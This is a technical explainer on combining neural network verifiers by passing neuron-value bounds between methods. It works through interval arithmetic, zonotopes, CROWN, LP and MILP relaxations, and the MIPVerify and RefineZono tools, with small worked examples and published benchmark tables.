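# Combining neural network verifiers by passing neuron-value bounds from one method to another

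## What neuron bounds are and how a second method uses them

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove that a trained network behaves correctly on every input in some region. Most verifiers compute neuron bounds, which are lower and upper limits on the values each neuron can take over that region. A second method can start from these bounds, which leaves it less to approximate or search. Since at least 2017, researchers have built verifiers that pair a supplier, which computes neuron bounds, with a receiver, which uses them.

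### The verification question

The standard example is local robustness. Take an image classifier f, which computes one score per label and picks the label with the highest score, and an image x that it classifies correctly. Suppose that someone may change each pixel by up to a small amount ε. The network is locally robust at x if no such change alters the label:

for every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε at each pixel i, argmax f(x′) = argmax f(x).

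The region here is a box, with one interval per pixel. It contains too many images to test one by one, and an attack that finds no misclassified image doesn't prove that none exists, since a stronger attack might find one. Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT*, explain that properties are usually local because the neighbourhood of one image is easy to define, while nobody can write down the set of all images that contain a pedestrian. When the inputs have a physical meaning, the property can cover a wider region. One property for ACAS Xu, a set of networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, requires the score for "clear of conflict" to be at most 1500 whenever the other aircraft is distant and much slower.

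Either way, the verifier has to bound a few numbers. For robustness, it adds one neuron per wrong label at the end of the network. Each added neuron's value is the correct label's score minus that wrong label's score. If the lower bounds on all these values are above zero, the network is robust at x.

### Phases of a neuron

Each neuron in a ReLU network computes x, a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs plus a constant, and then outputs its ReLU, y = max(x, 0). Neuron bounds are two numbers l and u with l ≤ x ≤ u, so they limit the neuron's value before the ReLU is applied. The bounds are sound if every input in the region satisfies them, even if they are not tight.

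Weighted sums are linear, so all the difficulty comes from the ReLU, which has an inactive phase (output 0) and an active phase (output x). If u ≤ 0, the neuron is inactive over the whole region, and if l ≥ 0, it is active throughout. In both cases, one linear formula describes it exactly. A network with k unstable neurons (those with l < 0 < u) may have up to 2ᵏ combinations of phases, and it is a different linear function in each. Computing the exact set of outputs is NP-complete, as Lemesle and colleagues note, so practical verifiers compute sets that contain every output the network can produce and possibly some it can't.

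A tiny network is enough to compare the methods. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and two hidden neurons, p = x₁ + x₂ and q = x₁ − x₂. *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (Liao, Genest and colleagues, 2025) uses this first layer in a worked example. Let the output be r = ReLU(p) + ReLU(q). When both neurons are active, r equals 2x₁, and when only one is active, r equals p or q alone. In either case r is at most 2, so its true range is [0, 2].

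### From interval arithmetic to linear bounds

Interval arithmetic is the fastest way to compute neuron bounds. For an upper bound on a weighted sum, it multiplies each positive weight by the upper bound of its input and each negative weight by the lower bound, and adds the results. For a lower bound, it swaps the upper and lower input bounds. A ReLU turns [l, u] into [max(l, 0), max(u, 0)]. In the example, p and q both lie in [−2, 2], their ReLU outputs lie in [0, 2], and r lies in [0, 4].

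The value 4 is impossible because it would need p = 2 and q = 2 at once, but p = 2 requires x₂ = 1 and q = 2 requires x₂ = −1. Interval arithmetic misses this conflict because it treats p and q as if they varied independently. Lemesle and colleagues give a minimal example of the same weakness, in which interval arithmetic evaluates x − x as [−2, 2] instead of 0 for x in [−1, 1]. Every layer adds to the slack, so the bounds can become very loose in a deep network.

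Zonotopes keep track of some of these dependencies. A zonotope describes each quantity as a centre plus a weighted sum of noise symbols ε₁, ε₂, …, each ranging over [−1, 1], and all quantities share the same symbols. With x₁ = ε₁ and x₂ = ε₂, the hidden neurons are exactly p = ε₁ + ε₂ and q = ε₁ − ε₂. The bounds of any quantity are its centre plus or minus the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients. Because the symbols are shared, they can cancel. Lemesle and colleagues take y₀ = 3ε₀ + 2ε₁ − 2 and y₁ = ε₀ + 2ε₁ and ask whether y₀ ≤ y₁. The separate intervals, [−7, 3] and [−3, 3], overlap, so they can't settle the question. The difference y₀ − y₁ = 2ε₀ − 2 lies in [−4, 0], which proves that y₀ ≤ y₁. For the same reason, a verifier gives the difference between two scores its own neuron.

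An unstable ReLU is not linear, so the zonotope method replaces it with a sloping band that contains it:

y = a·x + b/2 + (b/2)·ε_new, with a = u/(u − l) and b = −u·l/(u − l).

The bounds l and u determine the slope a of the band and its height b. For p and q, with bounds [−2, 2], a is 1/2 and b is 1. Adding the two outputs gives r = 1 + ε₁ + ε₃/2 + ε₄/2, where ε₃ and ε₄ are the new symbols, so r lies in [−1, 3]. The upper bound is tighter than the 4 from interval arithmetic, but the lower bound is looser than interval arithmetic's 0, which reflects the fact that a sum of two ReLU outputs can't be negative. The method also needs more computation, because every unstable neuron adds a symbol that each later operation has to carry.

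Bound propagation, under the names CROWN and DeepPoly, works with two straight lines for each ReLU, one above it and one below. Zhao, Hijazi and colleagues (2024), in *Bound Tightening using Rolling-Horizon Decomposition for Neural Network Verification*, point out that the two methods use the same relaxation and so produce the same bounds. To bound r from above, the method replaces each ReLU by its upper line, which for bounds [−2, 2] is x/2 + 1, and then substitutes backwards towards the input:

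r ≤ (p/2 + 1) + (q/2 + 1) = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The input x₂ has cancelled because the method substituted numbers for the inputs only at the end. Any line y = α·x with a slope α between 0 and 1 is a sound lower bound on the ReLU. With α = 0 for both neurons, the lower bound on r is 0, and with α = 1 it is −2. Standard CROWN picks the slopes by a rule of thumb, while α-CROWN searches for the best ones by gradient descent. Because every slope in the range is sound, α-CROWN can stop the search at any point and still have a valid bound.

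Even what looks like a single algorithm uses one method's bounds in another. CROWN needs l and u for each ReLU before it can draw its lines. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) describes the usual order. Interval arithmetic gives initial bounds and finds the stable neurons, then backward passes tighten the bounds inside the network, and then a last pass runs from the output.

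### The exact encoding and the triangle

The more expensive methods hand the network to an optimisation solver. Linear programming (LP) maximises or minimises a linear expression under linear constraints. Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) also allows yes-or-no variables, and one such variable per unstable neuron is enough to describe a ReLU exactly. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, use these constraints:

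- y ≥ x
- y ≥ 0
- y ≤ u·a
- y ≤ x − l·(1 − a)
- a ∈ {0, 1}

The variable a records the phase. With a = 0, the third constraint becomes y ≤ 0, so y must be 0. The fourth becomes y ≤ x − l, which excludes nothing because x is never below l. With a = 1, the fourth constraint becomes y ≤ x, so y must equal x, and the third becomes y ≤ u, which also excludes nothing. The bounds l and u thus keep each constraint from excluding anything in the phase where it should not apply. Any sound pair of bounds does this, however loose. An unsound pair would exclude real inputs, and the solver could then miss a counterexample.

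Looseness matters because of how MILP solvers work. They begin by relaxing the problem, letting a take any value between 0 and 1, which turns it into an LP. The third and fourth constraints then allow the largest y where their right-hand sides meet, at a = (x − l)/(u − l). Substituting this value gives

y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

This inequality, together with y ≥ x and y ≥ 0, forms the triangle relaxation. Its corners are (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u) on a graph of y against x. Liao and colleagues prove that the relaxed encoding is equivalent to the triangle, and Tjeng and colleagues note that the triangle is the convex hull of the ReLU between l and u. No convex relaxation of a single ReLU can be smaller if l and u are all we know about x.

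To compute LP bounds on a neuron, a solver maximises and then minimises its value, with every earlier unstable ReLU replaced by a triangle. In the example this gives r in [0, 3]. The solver can reach 3 by setting x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, so that p and q are both 1, and letting each ReLU output 1.5 where the real one outputs 1. CROWN reached the same interval with less computation, but in general an LP is at least as tight, because it keeps both lower edges of the triangle while CROWN uses only one line. Zhao and colleagues stress that interval arithmetic, CROWN, α-CROWN and LP all rely on linear relaxations of single ReLUs, so none can give tighter bounds than the best such relaxation. This limit is known as the convex relaxation barrier. To get tighter bounds, a method has to treat at least some phases as yes-or-no variables.

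MILP bounds do this. When a is restricted to 0 or 1 for both p and q, the solver finds the true range [0, 2]. In the worst case, its running time grows exponentially with the number of binary variables. Tjeng and colleagues observe, however, that if the solver runs out of time, the best upper limit it has established so far is still a valid bound.

| Method | Bounds on r | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
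| Interval arithmetic | [0, 4] | About two operations for each operation of the network |
| Zonotopes | [−1, 3] | A further noise symbol for each unstable neuron |
| CROWN/DeepPoly | [0, 3] | Backward passes through the network |
| LP | [0, 3] | Two linear programs per neuron |
| MILP | [0, 2] | Two integer programs per neuron, exponential in the worst case |

### Complete verifiers and branch and bound

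Suppose we want to prove that r ≤ 2.5. This is true, but the first four methods in the table cannot prove it because their upper bounds are 3 or more. A verifier built on any one of them alone would have to return "unknown". Such a verifier is called incomplete because it cannot settle every question, although its proofs are correct. A complete verifier always returns a proof or a counterexample if given enough time. Under a time limit, it also leaves some questions open.

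Besides solving one large MILP, the other common way to achieve completeness is branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases and applies a fast bounding method to each. To prove r ≤ 2.5, it might first split on whether p is active. If p is inactive, r = ReLU(q), which is at most 2, so the property holds. If p is active, the bound is r ≤ p + q/2 + 1, which can still reach 3, so this case needs a further split on q. If q is also active, r = 2x₁ ≤ 2, and if q is inactive, r = p ≤ 2, so two splits are enough to prove the property.

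Splitting on neuron phases always terminates for a ReLU network because the number of neurons is finite. Once a case fixes every phase, the network is linear there and an LP can decide the case exactly. Some verifiers instead split the input box into smaller boxes, and Lemesle and colleagues' tool PyRAT offers both kinds of split. MILP solvers also run branch and bound, but on the variables a, with an LP at every node of the search. Good neuron bounds therefore help MILP-based complete verifiers for much the same reasons as they help branch-and-bound ones.

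### How a tighter bound helps the receiver

A tighter bound helps most when it crosses zero. Suppose a receiver has computed an upper bound of 0.3 for a neuron whose lower bound is negative, and a supplier can show that the value never exceeds −0.1. The neuron is then inactive over the whole region. Its variable a disappears from the integer program, its relaxation becomes exact, and the worst-case number of phase combinations halves. Once the phase is known, tightening the bound further doesn't improve that neuron's own encoding.

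Tightening a bound shrinks the relaxation even if the bound doesn't reach zero. The triangle has a base of length −l and a height of u, so its area is −l·u/2. For a neuron with bounds [−2, 2], the area is 2. If the first method raises the lower bound to −1, the area falls to 1. If it raises the lower bound to 0 or more, the triangle collapses onto the line y = x and the ReLU is exactly linear. Tighter bounds also reduce the error at a single point. At x = 0, where the real output is 0, the triangle allows outputs up to 1 with the bounds [−2, 2] and up to 2/3 with [−1, 2].

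The same change helps CROWN in another way. With [−2, 2], its two extreme lower lines, y = 0 and y = x, each leave an area of 4 below the upper line. With [−1, 2], y = 0 leaves an area of 3 and y = x leaves only 1.5, so y = x is clearly the better choice. A smaller relaxation in one layer also means tighter bounds in the next, where more neurons may then have settled phases.

A tighter bound can also close a branch of a search early. If the property were r ≤ 3.5, a receiver using interval arithmetic would have an upper bound of 4 and would start splitting, while one given the bound of 3 would finish without splitting. A bound on a hidden neuron can have the same effect. If the search assumes that a neuron is active but the supplier has shown that its value is always negative, no input belongs to that branch, so the verifier can drop it and every case below it.

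### Intersecting bounds, and the reduced product

Two methods often produce intervals for the same neuron that overlap without either containing the other. Suppose one gives [−2, 1.5] and the other gives [−1, 2]. If both are sound, every value the neuron takes lies in both intervals, and so in their intersection, [−1, 1.5]. These merged bounds are tighter than either original, and the triangle's area is 0.75, compared with 1.5 and 1. The method that receives the bounds only has to keep the larger lower bound and the smaller upper bound, regardless of how each was computed. MIPVerify, Tjeng and colleagues' verifier, updates its bounds this way as it moves from a fast method to a slower one.

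The argument requires both intervals to hold for the same neuron over the same region, which needs careful checking once a search has begun to split the region into cases. If they do, the argument holds regardless of which method is stronger overall. In the small network, interval arithmetic puts r in [0, 4] and zonotopes put it in [−1, 3]. Their intersection is [0, 3], the same interval the LP found, and it takes much less computation to obtain.

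The idea is much older than neural network verification. It comes from abstract interpretation, a theory for proving facts about programs by running them on descriptions of sets of values instead of on single values. Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced the theory in *Abstract interpretation* (1977), which already included intervals. According to Cousot (2024), in *A Personal Historical Perspective on Abstract Interpretation*, Radhia Cousot had proposed starting with intervals after attending a summer school in 1973. The Cousots' *Systematic Design of Program Analysis Frameworks* (1979) introduced a way to combine analyses, called the reduced product.

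*A Survey on Product Operators in Abstract Interpretation* (Cortesi, Costantini and Ferrara, 2013) gives the example of combining an analysis that tracks intervals with one that tracks whether a number is odd or even. If the first finds that a whole number is between 2 and 4 and the second finds that it is odd, the number must be 3. Neither analysis could have found this alone. Running the two separately and comparing their results at the end is called a Cartesian product. The reduced product lets each analysis refine the other's results after every operation, so that later steps start from better information.

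Cousot, Cousot and Mauborgne (2011) formalize this in *The Reduced Product of Abstract Domains and the Combination of Decision Procedures*. A pair of descriptions represents the values that satisfy both. A reduction replaces the pair with another pair that is at least as precise and represents the same values, so a verifier can repeat it any number of times without losing soundness. For example, replacing both [−2, 1.5] and [−1, 2] with [−1, 1.5] is a reduction.

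Some network verifiers use the idea under its original name or a similar one. Mazzucato and Urban added a general reduced product to Libra, a tool for certifying the fairness of networks, in *Reduced Products of Abstract Domains for Fairness Certification of Neural Networks*. PyRAT always runs interval arithmetic alongside its other analyses and intersects the results. Lemesle and colleagues explain that interval arithmetic is exact on a single ReLU, while a zonotope overapproximates it. In the small network, the zonotope for ReLU(p) ranges over [−1, 2], and interval arithmetic corrects this to [0, 2] before the error reaches the next layer.

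Cortesi and colleagues say that a reduced product requires the computation for both analyses plus that for the reduction. They warn that the reduction can be slow and that programmers have to write a new one for every pair of analyses. Neuron bounds largely avoid both problems. The reduction takes one comparison per lower bound and one per upper bound, and it works for any two methods that can express their results as intervals. Nearly all of the extra time therefore goes to computing the supplier's bounds, and the combination is faster than the receiver alone when those bounds save the receiver more time than they took to compute.

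## MIPVerify: interval and LP bounds supplied to an integer program

Tjeng and colleagues built MIPVerify around this balance between the time spent computing bounds and the time those bounds save. They first described it in 2017 and presented it at ICLR in 2019. Interval arithmetic and LP run first to compute the bounds l and u for the ReLUs. Gurobi, a commercial MILP solver, then receives these bounds and decides the robustness question exactly.

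Researchers had already used MILP solvers to verify networks, but only much smaller ones. MIPVerify was run on a classifier with 107,496 ReLUs that labels small colour photographs, and it reached its time limit on only 0.31% of the test images. For one classifier of MNIST handwritten digits, at ε = 0.1 (pixel values run from 0 to 1), it found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the test images and proved the rest robust. Previously, a strong attack had shown that this figure was at least 4.11%, and the best proofs had shown that it was at most 5.82%.

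### Progressive bounds tightening

MIPVerify works from the input layer towards the output, because the LP for a neuron needs bounds on the neurons before it. It has a list of bounding procedures, ordered from cheapest to most expensive, and treats each ReLU as follows:

1. Start with l = −∞ and u = +∞.
2. Compute an upper bound with the cheapest procedure and keep it if it is smaller than u. If u ≤ 0, stop, because the neuron is inactive.
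3. Compute a lower bound with the same procedure and keep it if it is larger than l. If l ≥ 0, stop, because the neuron is active.
4. If the phase is still open, repeat steps 2 and 3 with the next procedure.
5. If no procedure settles the phase, give the neuron a binary variable and encode it with the best l and u found.

Suppose that the small network from the previous section has a second layer, whose neurons take r as their input. Interval arithmetic put r in [0, 4] and LP put it in [0, 3]. A neuron with the value r − 5 has an interval upper bound of −1, so it is inactive and MIPVerify stops after one calculation. For r + 1, interval arithmetic gives [1, 5], so the neuron is active. For r − 3.5 it gives [−3.5, 0.5], which includes both negative and positive values, so MIPVerify solves an LP for the upper bound. The result is −0.5, which makes the neuron inactive and the second LP unnecessary.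 Of these four neurons, only r − 1 needs both LPs. They shrink its bounds from [−1, 3] to [−1, 2], but it remains unstable.

Stopping early doesn't weaken the integer program. In the first layer, MIPVerify never needs LP. The pixels vary independently, so interval arithmetic already gives the best possible bounds there.

The same idea works for the output labels. If one label's highest possible score is below another's lowest possible score, the first label can never have the top score, so MIPVerify drops it from the problem.

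According to the *Core Operations* page of MIPVerify's documentation, if a solver call runs out of time, the tool keeps the tighter of the solver's best bound so far and the interval bound. If the call finishes with a bound looser than the interval bound, MIPVerify raises an error. A finished LP or MILP should never give a looser bound than interval arithmetic, so this check can reveal faults in the method that supplied the bound with little extra computation.

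### Build time and solve time

Tjeng and colleagues divide the time spent on each image into build time, for computing the bounds, and solve time, for the main integer program. Bounds that take longer to compute increase build time but usually reduce solve time. MIPVerify can also solve a separate MILP for each neuron bound, but the published experiments used only interval and LP bounds.

A MIPVerify tutorial illustrates the trade-off on one MNIST digit, where the task is to find the smallest change that makes the network classify the image as a 9. The solver took about 52 seconds and 3,276 search nodes with interval bounds, and about 43 seconds and 2,020 nodes with LP bounds. Both integer programs had 60 binary variables, so the LP bounds fixed the phase of no additional neurons and shortened the search only by tightening the relaxations. These results are for one query on one image, and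 the tutorial advises users to find the "sweet spot" for their own problem.

Plate, Hahn and colleagues (2025) later tested this in *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks*. They trained 1,080 small networks to approximate functions of two inputs, then used a MILP solver to minimise each network's output, a task that differs from verification but uses the same encoding. Replacing interval bounds with LP bounds roughly halved the distance between l and u and raised the share of stable neurons by 5.5 percentage points. Among the problems solved with both sets of bounds, the typical time fell by 43%, but the total number of problems solved within the 300-second limit hardly changed.

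It is less clear whether MILP bounds on every neuron are worth the time they take to compute. Plate and colleagues left them out, arguing that computing them soon takes more time than it saves. Badilla, Goycoolea and colleagues (2023) tested them in *Computational Tradeoffs of Optimization-Based Bound Tightening in ReLU Networks*, using robustness problems for MNIST networks of four architectures. They compared MILP bounds with LP bounds and with "naive" bounds, which use one worst-case number for a whole layer and are cruder than interval arithmetic. The naive bounds were good enough for the shallow networks and the MILP bounds gave the best results on the deepest, but LP bounds were the best general choice.

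But Badilla and colleagues gave the solver a full hour for each problem, regardless of how long the bounds had taken to compute. Their result for the deepest networks therefore leaves out the main drawback of MILP bounds, the time needed to compute them, and doesn't really contradict Plate and colleagues. It is most relevant to someone who will reuse the same bounds in many problems.

### The ablation

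None of the four earlier MILP-based verifiers had public code, so Tjeng and colleagues could not run MIPVerify against them. They instead removed one feature of MIPVerify at a time to approximate what the earlier verifiers lacked. The test network, LPd-CNN_A, has two convolutional layers, one fully connected layer and 4,804 ReLUs. It was trained to minimise an LP-based bound on the worst-case error, which makes networks easier to verify. The table gives averages per MNIST image at ε = 0.1.

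| Version | Build time (s) | Solve time (s) | Total (s) | Mean search nodes | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full MIPVerify | 3.44 | 0.08 | 3.52 | 1.91 | 0% |
| LP used directly | 7.66 | 0.11 | 7.77 | 1.91 | 0% |
| Bounds ignore the restricted input region | 1.49 | 56.47 | 57.96 | 649.63 | 0.47% |
| Symmetric bounds | 4,465.11 | 133.03 | 4,598.15 | 1,279.06 | 3% |

The second and third rows show the effect of changing the source of the bounds. Using LP without trying interval arithmetic first more than doubles the build time. The mean number of search nodes stays at 1.91, which is good evidence that the LPs that interval arithmetic lets the method skip would not have helped the solver.

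In the third row, MIPVerify computes bounds that hold for every valid image, then adds the constraint that the input lies within ε of a particular image. The bounds are still sound because the region around that image lies inside the set of all valid images. They can also be reused for other images, so most of the work happens once. That initial computation took 3,593 seconds, which the table excludes. Spread over the 10,000 MNIST test images, it would add about 0.4 seconds each, so reuse saves roughly 1.6 seconds of build time per image. However, it adds 56 seconds of solve time, because many neurons that are stable near one image are unstable over the set of all images.

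In the fourth row, MIPVerify replaces l and u in the ReLU constraints with −M and M, where M is the larger of −l and u. A neuron with bounds [−1, 2] then gets the constraints for [−2, 2], which doubles the area of its triangle from 1 to 2. Three of the four earlier verifiers encoded ReLUs this way. Most of the 4,598 seconds is build time, and Tjeng and colleagues don't explain why it rose so much. Solve time is a better measure of the encoding's effect, and it rose from 0.08 to 133 seconds.

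LPd-CNN_A is an easy network for this method. The bounds were tight enough that the full version of MIPVerify reached an answer on more than 95% of the images without branching on any binary variable. A harder network would require more branching, and the ratios between the rows could be quite different.

### Unstable neurons and network size

One might expect verification time to depend mainly on the size of the network. The results for five MNIST networks at ε = 0.1 show otherwise:

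| Network | ReLUs | Unstable ReLUs (mean) | Labels ruled out (mean) | Time per image (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPd-CNN_A | 4,804 | 121 | 6.57 | 3.52 |
| Adv-CNN_A | 4,804 | 546 | 3.14 | 135.74 |
| LPd-CNN_B | 48,064 | 312 | 6.87 | 46.33 |
| Adv-MLP_B | 400 | 55 | 4.77 | 3.69 |
| SDPd-MLP_A | 500 | 298 | 0.00 | 312.43 |

LPd-CNN_A and Adv-CNN_A have the same architecture and differ only in their training. MIPVerify's bounds leave 121 ReLUs unstable in LPd-CNN_A and 546 in Adv-CNN_A, which was trained on adversarial examples and takes almost 40 times as long to verify. LPd-CNN_B has ten times as many ReLUs as Adv-CNN_A but takes a third of the time. The solver only has to branch on unstable neurons, so tens of thousands of stable ones add relatively little work.

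The number of unstable neurons only partly explains verification time. SDPd-MLP_A has fewer of them than Adv-CNN_A but is still the slowest network in the table, perhaps because MIPVerify could rule out none of its labels in advance. MIPVerify timed out on 372 of this network's images that a verifier based on semidefinite programming had certified. The large photograph classifier had about 1,906 unstable ReLUs but needed only 15.23 seconds per image. Tjeng and colleagues report that verification time correlates with both the number of unstable neurons and the number of labels not ruled out in advance.

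Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, ran a more controlled test. They trained MNIST networks in exactly the same way except for the weight of one extra penalty, and verified them all with MIPVerify. For each ReLU, the penalty is

−tanh(1 + l·u).

The penalty is close to 1 when a neuron is clearly unstable, because l·u is then a large negative number, and close to −1 when l and u have the same sign and are far from zero. Training therefore pushes neurons towards being always active or always inactive. The bounds come from interval arithmetic, which is fast enough to run at every training step.

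With a strong penalty, the network had 16% as many unstable ReLUs as the one trained without it, and the solver was 65 times faster. Test accuracy fell by one percentage point. Milder penalties reduced accuracy by less than half a point on MNIST and made solving 4 to 13 times faster. On the hardest task, colour photographs at ε = 8/255, the share of images that MIPVerify could prove robust rose from 7.09% to 20.27%, but test accuracy fell much further, from 50.69% to 40.45%.

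These speedups are for solve time only. At ε = 0.1, the mild penalty cut the average solve time on MNIST from 6.43 to 0.49 seconds, but build times for the MNIST networks were between 4 and 10 seconds, so the total time per image fell by a much smaller factor than the solve time did. Once a network has few unstable neurons, most of the remaining time is spent computing bounds, and a faster way of computing them helps more than a faster solver.

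### Where MILP encodings get their bounds now

MIPVerify's timings are dated, since Tjeng and colleagues ran their experiments on eight CPU cores with Gurobi 7.5.2. The choice of solver alone made a large difference. On LPd-CNN_A, the average time was 3.52 seconds with Gurobi, 18.92 seconds with Cbc and 35.78 seconds with GLPK, the last two being open-source solvers.

The procedure for tightening bounds doesn't depend on which methods are in the list, so it has stayed relevant longer than the timings. Tjeng and colleagues pointed out that several existing methods were slower but tighter than interval arithmetic and faster but looser than LP, and that adding one of these could reduce build times further. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) soon supported this suggestion in *Boosting Robustness Certification of Neural Networks*, where they verified a small MNIST network in 28 seconds per image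 with zonotope bounds, compared with 35 seconds with LP bounds and 123 with interval bounds.

LP bounds remain in use, but *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) notes that computing them scales poorly to deep and large networks. It also says that in practice solvers combine several bound-tightening methods, often with additional heuristics.

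Specialised verifiers now get many of their neuron bounds from bound propagation. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) collects descriptions of the tools that entered this annual contest. The winner, α,β-CROWN, mainly uses bound propagation with branch and bound, but for smaller networks it also has a MILP encoding, whose neuron bounds come from α-CROWN. Tjeng and colleagues had this kind of substitution in mind, though α-CROWN runs on a GPU. The second-placed tool, vibecheck, combines MILP solving with bound propagation and zonotopes. Another entrant, Bright, runs branch and bound on a GPU and can pass individual cases to a MILP solver under certain conditions.

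The rule of trying the method that needs the least computation first is also used outside MILP. In the Luna verifier, as LeCates and Wu describe it, CROWN tightens the bounds of only those neurons that interval arithmetic has left unstable.

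## RefineZono: bounds passed in both directions between zonotope analysis and a solver

MIPVerify passes bounds in one direction, from interval arithmetic and LP to an integer program. RefineZono, by Singh and colleagues, passes them in both directions between a zonotope analysis and a solver. The analysis gives the solver the bounds l and u, the solver tightens them, and the analysis continues from the tighter values. This usually gives the analysis better bounds for the next layer, which in turn improve the next problem it gives the solver.

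The zonotope analysis is DeepZ, which Singh, Gehr and colleagues had already presented as a standalone verifier in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*. DeepZ can analyse a network of 88,500 neurons in about two minutes, but it loses precision at every unstable ReLU, and the losses add up with depth. The solver is Gurobi, which solves integer programs exactly but is slow on deep networks. RefineZono uses Gurobi mainly in the early layers, where the problems it has to solve are still small.

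### A zonotope and a box

For every neuron, RefineZono stores an affine form (a centre plus weighted noise symbols) and an interval [l, u]. The analysis treats a network state as possible if it satisfies both, so it works with the intersection of a zonotope and a box. The affine forms record how the neurons depend on each other, while the box stores any better bounds the solver finds, which the affine forms may not capture.

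After each layer of weighted sums, RefineZono does the following:

1. It computes the new affine forms, which is exact for weighted sums, and reads off l and u.
2. It encodes the network up to this layer for the solver, using the best bounds found so far.
3. The solver minimises and maximises selected neurons, and RefineZono updates their intervals.
4. It applies the ReLU with the updated intervals and moves on to the next layer.

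A stable ReLU adds no error. For an unstable one, with x̂ for the input's affine form and ε_new for a fresh noise symbol, the output is

ŷ = λ·x̂ + μ + μ·ε_new, with λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −u·l/(2(u − l)).

This sloping band is the same one an ordinary zonotope analysis uses, except that l and u now come from the solver. The band is 2μ high and u − l wide, so its area is −u·l. Raising l from −1.5 to −1 with u = 1 cuts the area from 1.5 to 1. If the solver moves a bound across zero, the band disappears.

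The exchange is sound because each step keeps every real behaviour of the network. The solver's constraints allow all of these behaviours, so its bounds hold for all of them, and the band only has to cover the ReLU between those bounds. Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers*, automated this kind of argument. Their tool, ProveSound, uses a logic solver to show that no network, up to a limit on layer width, can break a verifier's rules. For RefineZono, it proved the ReLU rule in about a second and the rule for weighted sums, with up to 2,048 neurons per layer, in 330 seconds. However, the version they checked gives the output of an unstable ReLU the affine form u/2 + (u/2)·ε_new, which covers the interval [0, u], and ties the output to the input only through a separate constraint. The proof therefore doesn't cover the sloping band described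 above. It also covers only the mathematics of the rules, not the program that implements them.

### The method on a small network

Singh and colleagues illustrate RefineZono on a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1. The task is to prove that the first output, x₁₃, is always greater than the second, x₁₄. The inputs have the affine forms 0.5 + 0.5η₁ and 0.5 + 0.5η₂, where each η is a noise symbol in [−1, 1].

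The first layer computes x₃ = x₁ + x₂, which lies in [0, 2], and x₄ = x₁ − x₂, which lies in [−1, 1]. The first is never negative, so its ReLU output x₅ has the same affine form, 1 + 0.5η₁ + 0.5η₂. The second is unstable. With l = −1 and u = 1, λ is 0.5 and μ is 0.25, which gives

x₆ = 0.25 + 0.25η₁ − 0.25η₂ + 0.25η₃.

The second layer computes x₇ = x₅ − x₆ + 1 and x₈ = x₅ − x₆ − 1. Substituting the forms gives

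x₇ = 1.75 + 0.25η₁ + 0.75η₂ − 0.25η₃,

and x₈ is the same with −0.25 as its centre. The coefficients' absolute values sum to 1.25, so x₇ lies in [0.5, 3] and x₈ in [−1.5, 1].

Both lower bounds are too low. In the real network, x₅ − x₆ equals 2x₂ when x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₁ + x₂ otherwise, so it is never negative. The zonotope allows −0.5 because its band lets x₆ reach 0.5 at x₁ = x₂ = 0, where x₆ should be 0. The triangle relaxation allows the same point, so an LP would not have improved these bounds, but a MILP raises them to 1 and −1.

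The next ReLU leaves x₇ unchanged, so x₉ = x₇. For x₈ the refined interval is [−1, 1], which again gives λ = 0.5 and μ = 0.25:

x₁₀ = 0.125 + 0.125η₁ + 0.375η₂ − 0.125η₃ + 0.25η₄.

With the old interval, λ would have been 0.4 and μ 0.3.

The last layer computes x₁₁ = 2x₉ + x₁₀ + 1.25 and x₁₂ = x₉ − x₁₀ + 1. The zonotope puts x₁₁ at 4.875 ± 3.375 and x₁₂ at 2.625 ± 0.875, so their ranges overlap. (The paper prints 1.75 as the lower bound on x₁₁, but its own coefficients give 1.5. The proof doesn't depend on this number.)

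RefineZono now solves LPs. Since x₉ ≥ 1 and x₁₀ ≥ 0, x₁₁ is at least 2 + 0 + 1.25 = 3.25. For x₁₂, the triangle's lower edge gives x₁₀ ≥ x₈, and x₈ = x₉ − 2, so x₁₂ ≤ x₉ − (x₉ − 2) + 1 = 3. Both neurons are always positive, so the final ReLUs leave them unchanged. Since 3.25 > 3, the property holds.

| Neuron | DeepZ alone | RefineZono before the solver call | RefineZono after it |
|---|---|---|---|
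| x₇ | [0.5, 3] | [0.5, 3] | [1, 3] (MILP) |
| x₈ | [−1.5, 1] | [−1.5, 1] | [−1, 1] (MILP) |
| x₁₁ | [1.65, 8.25] | [1.5, 8.25] | [3.25, 8.25] (LP) |
| x₁₂ | [1.5, 3.6] | [1.75, 3.5] | [2, 3] (LP) |

The LP step depends on the earlier MILP step. If the LP used only the bound x₇ ≥ 0.5, its lower bound on x₁₁ would be 2.25, and the comparison with 3 would fail.

The example overstates the need for a solver because it compares the ranges of the two outputs separately. Their difference is x₉ + 2x₁₀ + 0.25. It is at least 0.75, because x₁₀ ≥ 0 and DeepZ's bound gives x₉ ≥ 0.5. Interval arithmetic on an added difference neuron would therefore have finished the proof without a solver. On real networks, RefineZono accounts for the dependence between the scores by checking whether the final zonotope contains any point at which a wrong label scores at least as high as the correct one.

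### When a smaller band gives a looser bound

In the table, RefineZono's lower bound on x₁₁ before the LP step is 1.5, which is worse than DeepZ's 1.65, even though RefineZono used a smaller band for x₈. The MILP changed the interval of x₈ but not its affine form, which still ranges down to −1.5. At x₈ = −1.5, the steeper new band reaches down to −0.75, while DeepZ's reaches only −0.6. No real input leads to that point, but the affine form of x₁₀ still includes it.

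*Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification* (Jordan, Dimakis and colleagues, 2022) proves that a better ReLU rule can avoid this. Given a zonotope and any sound box that does not contain it, the rule produces a new zonotope strictly inside the one from DeepZ, whichever method supplied the box.

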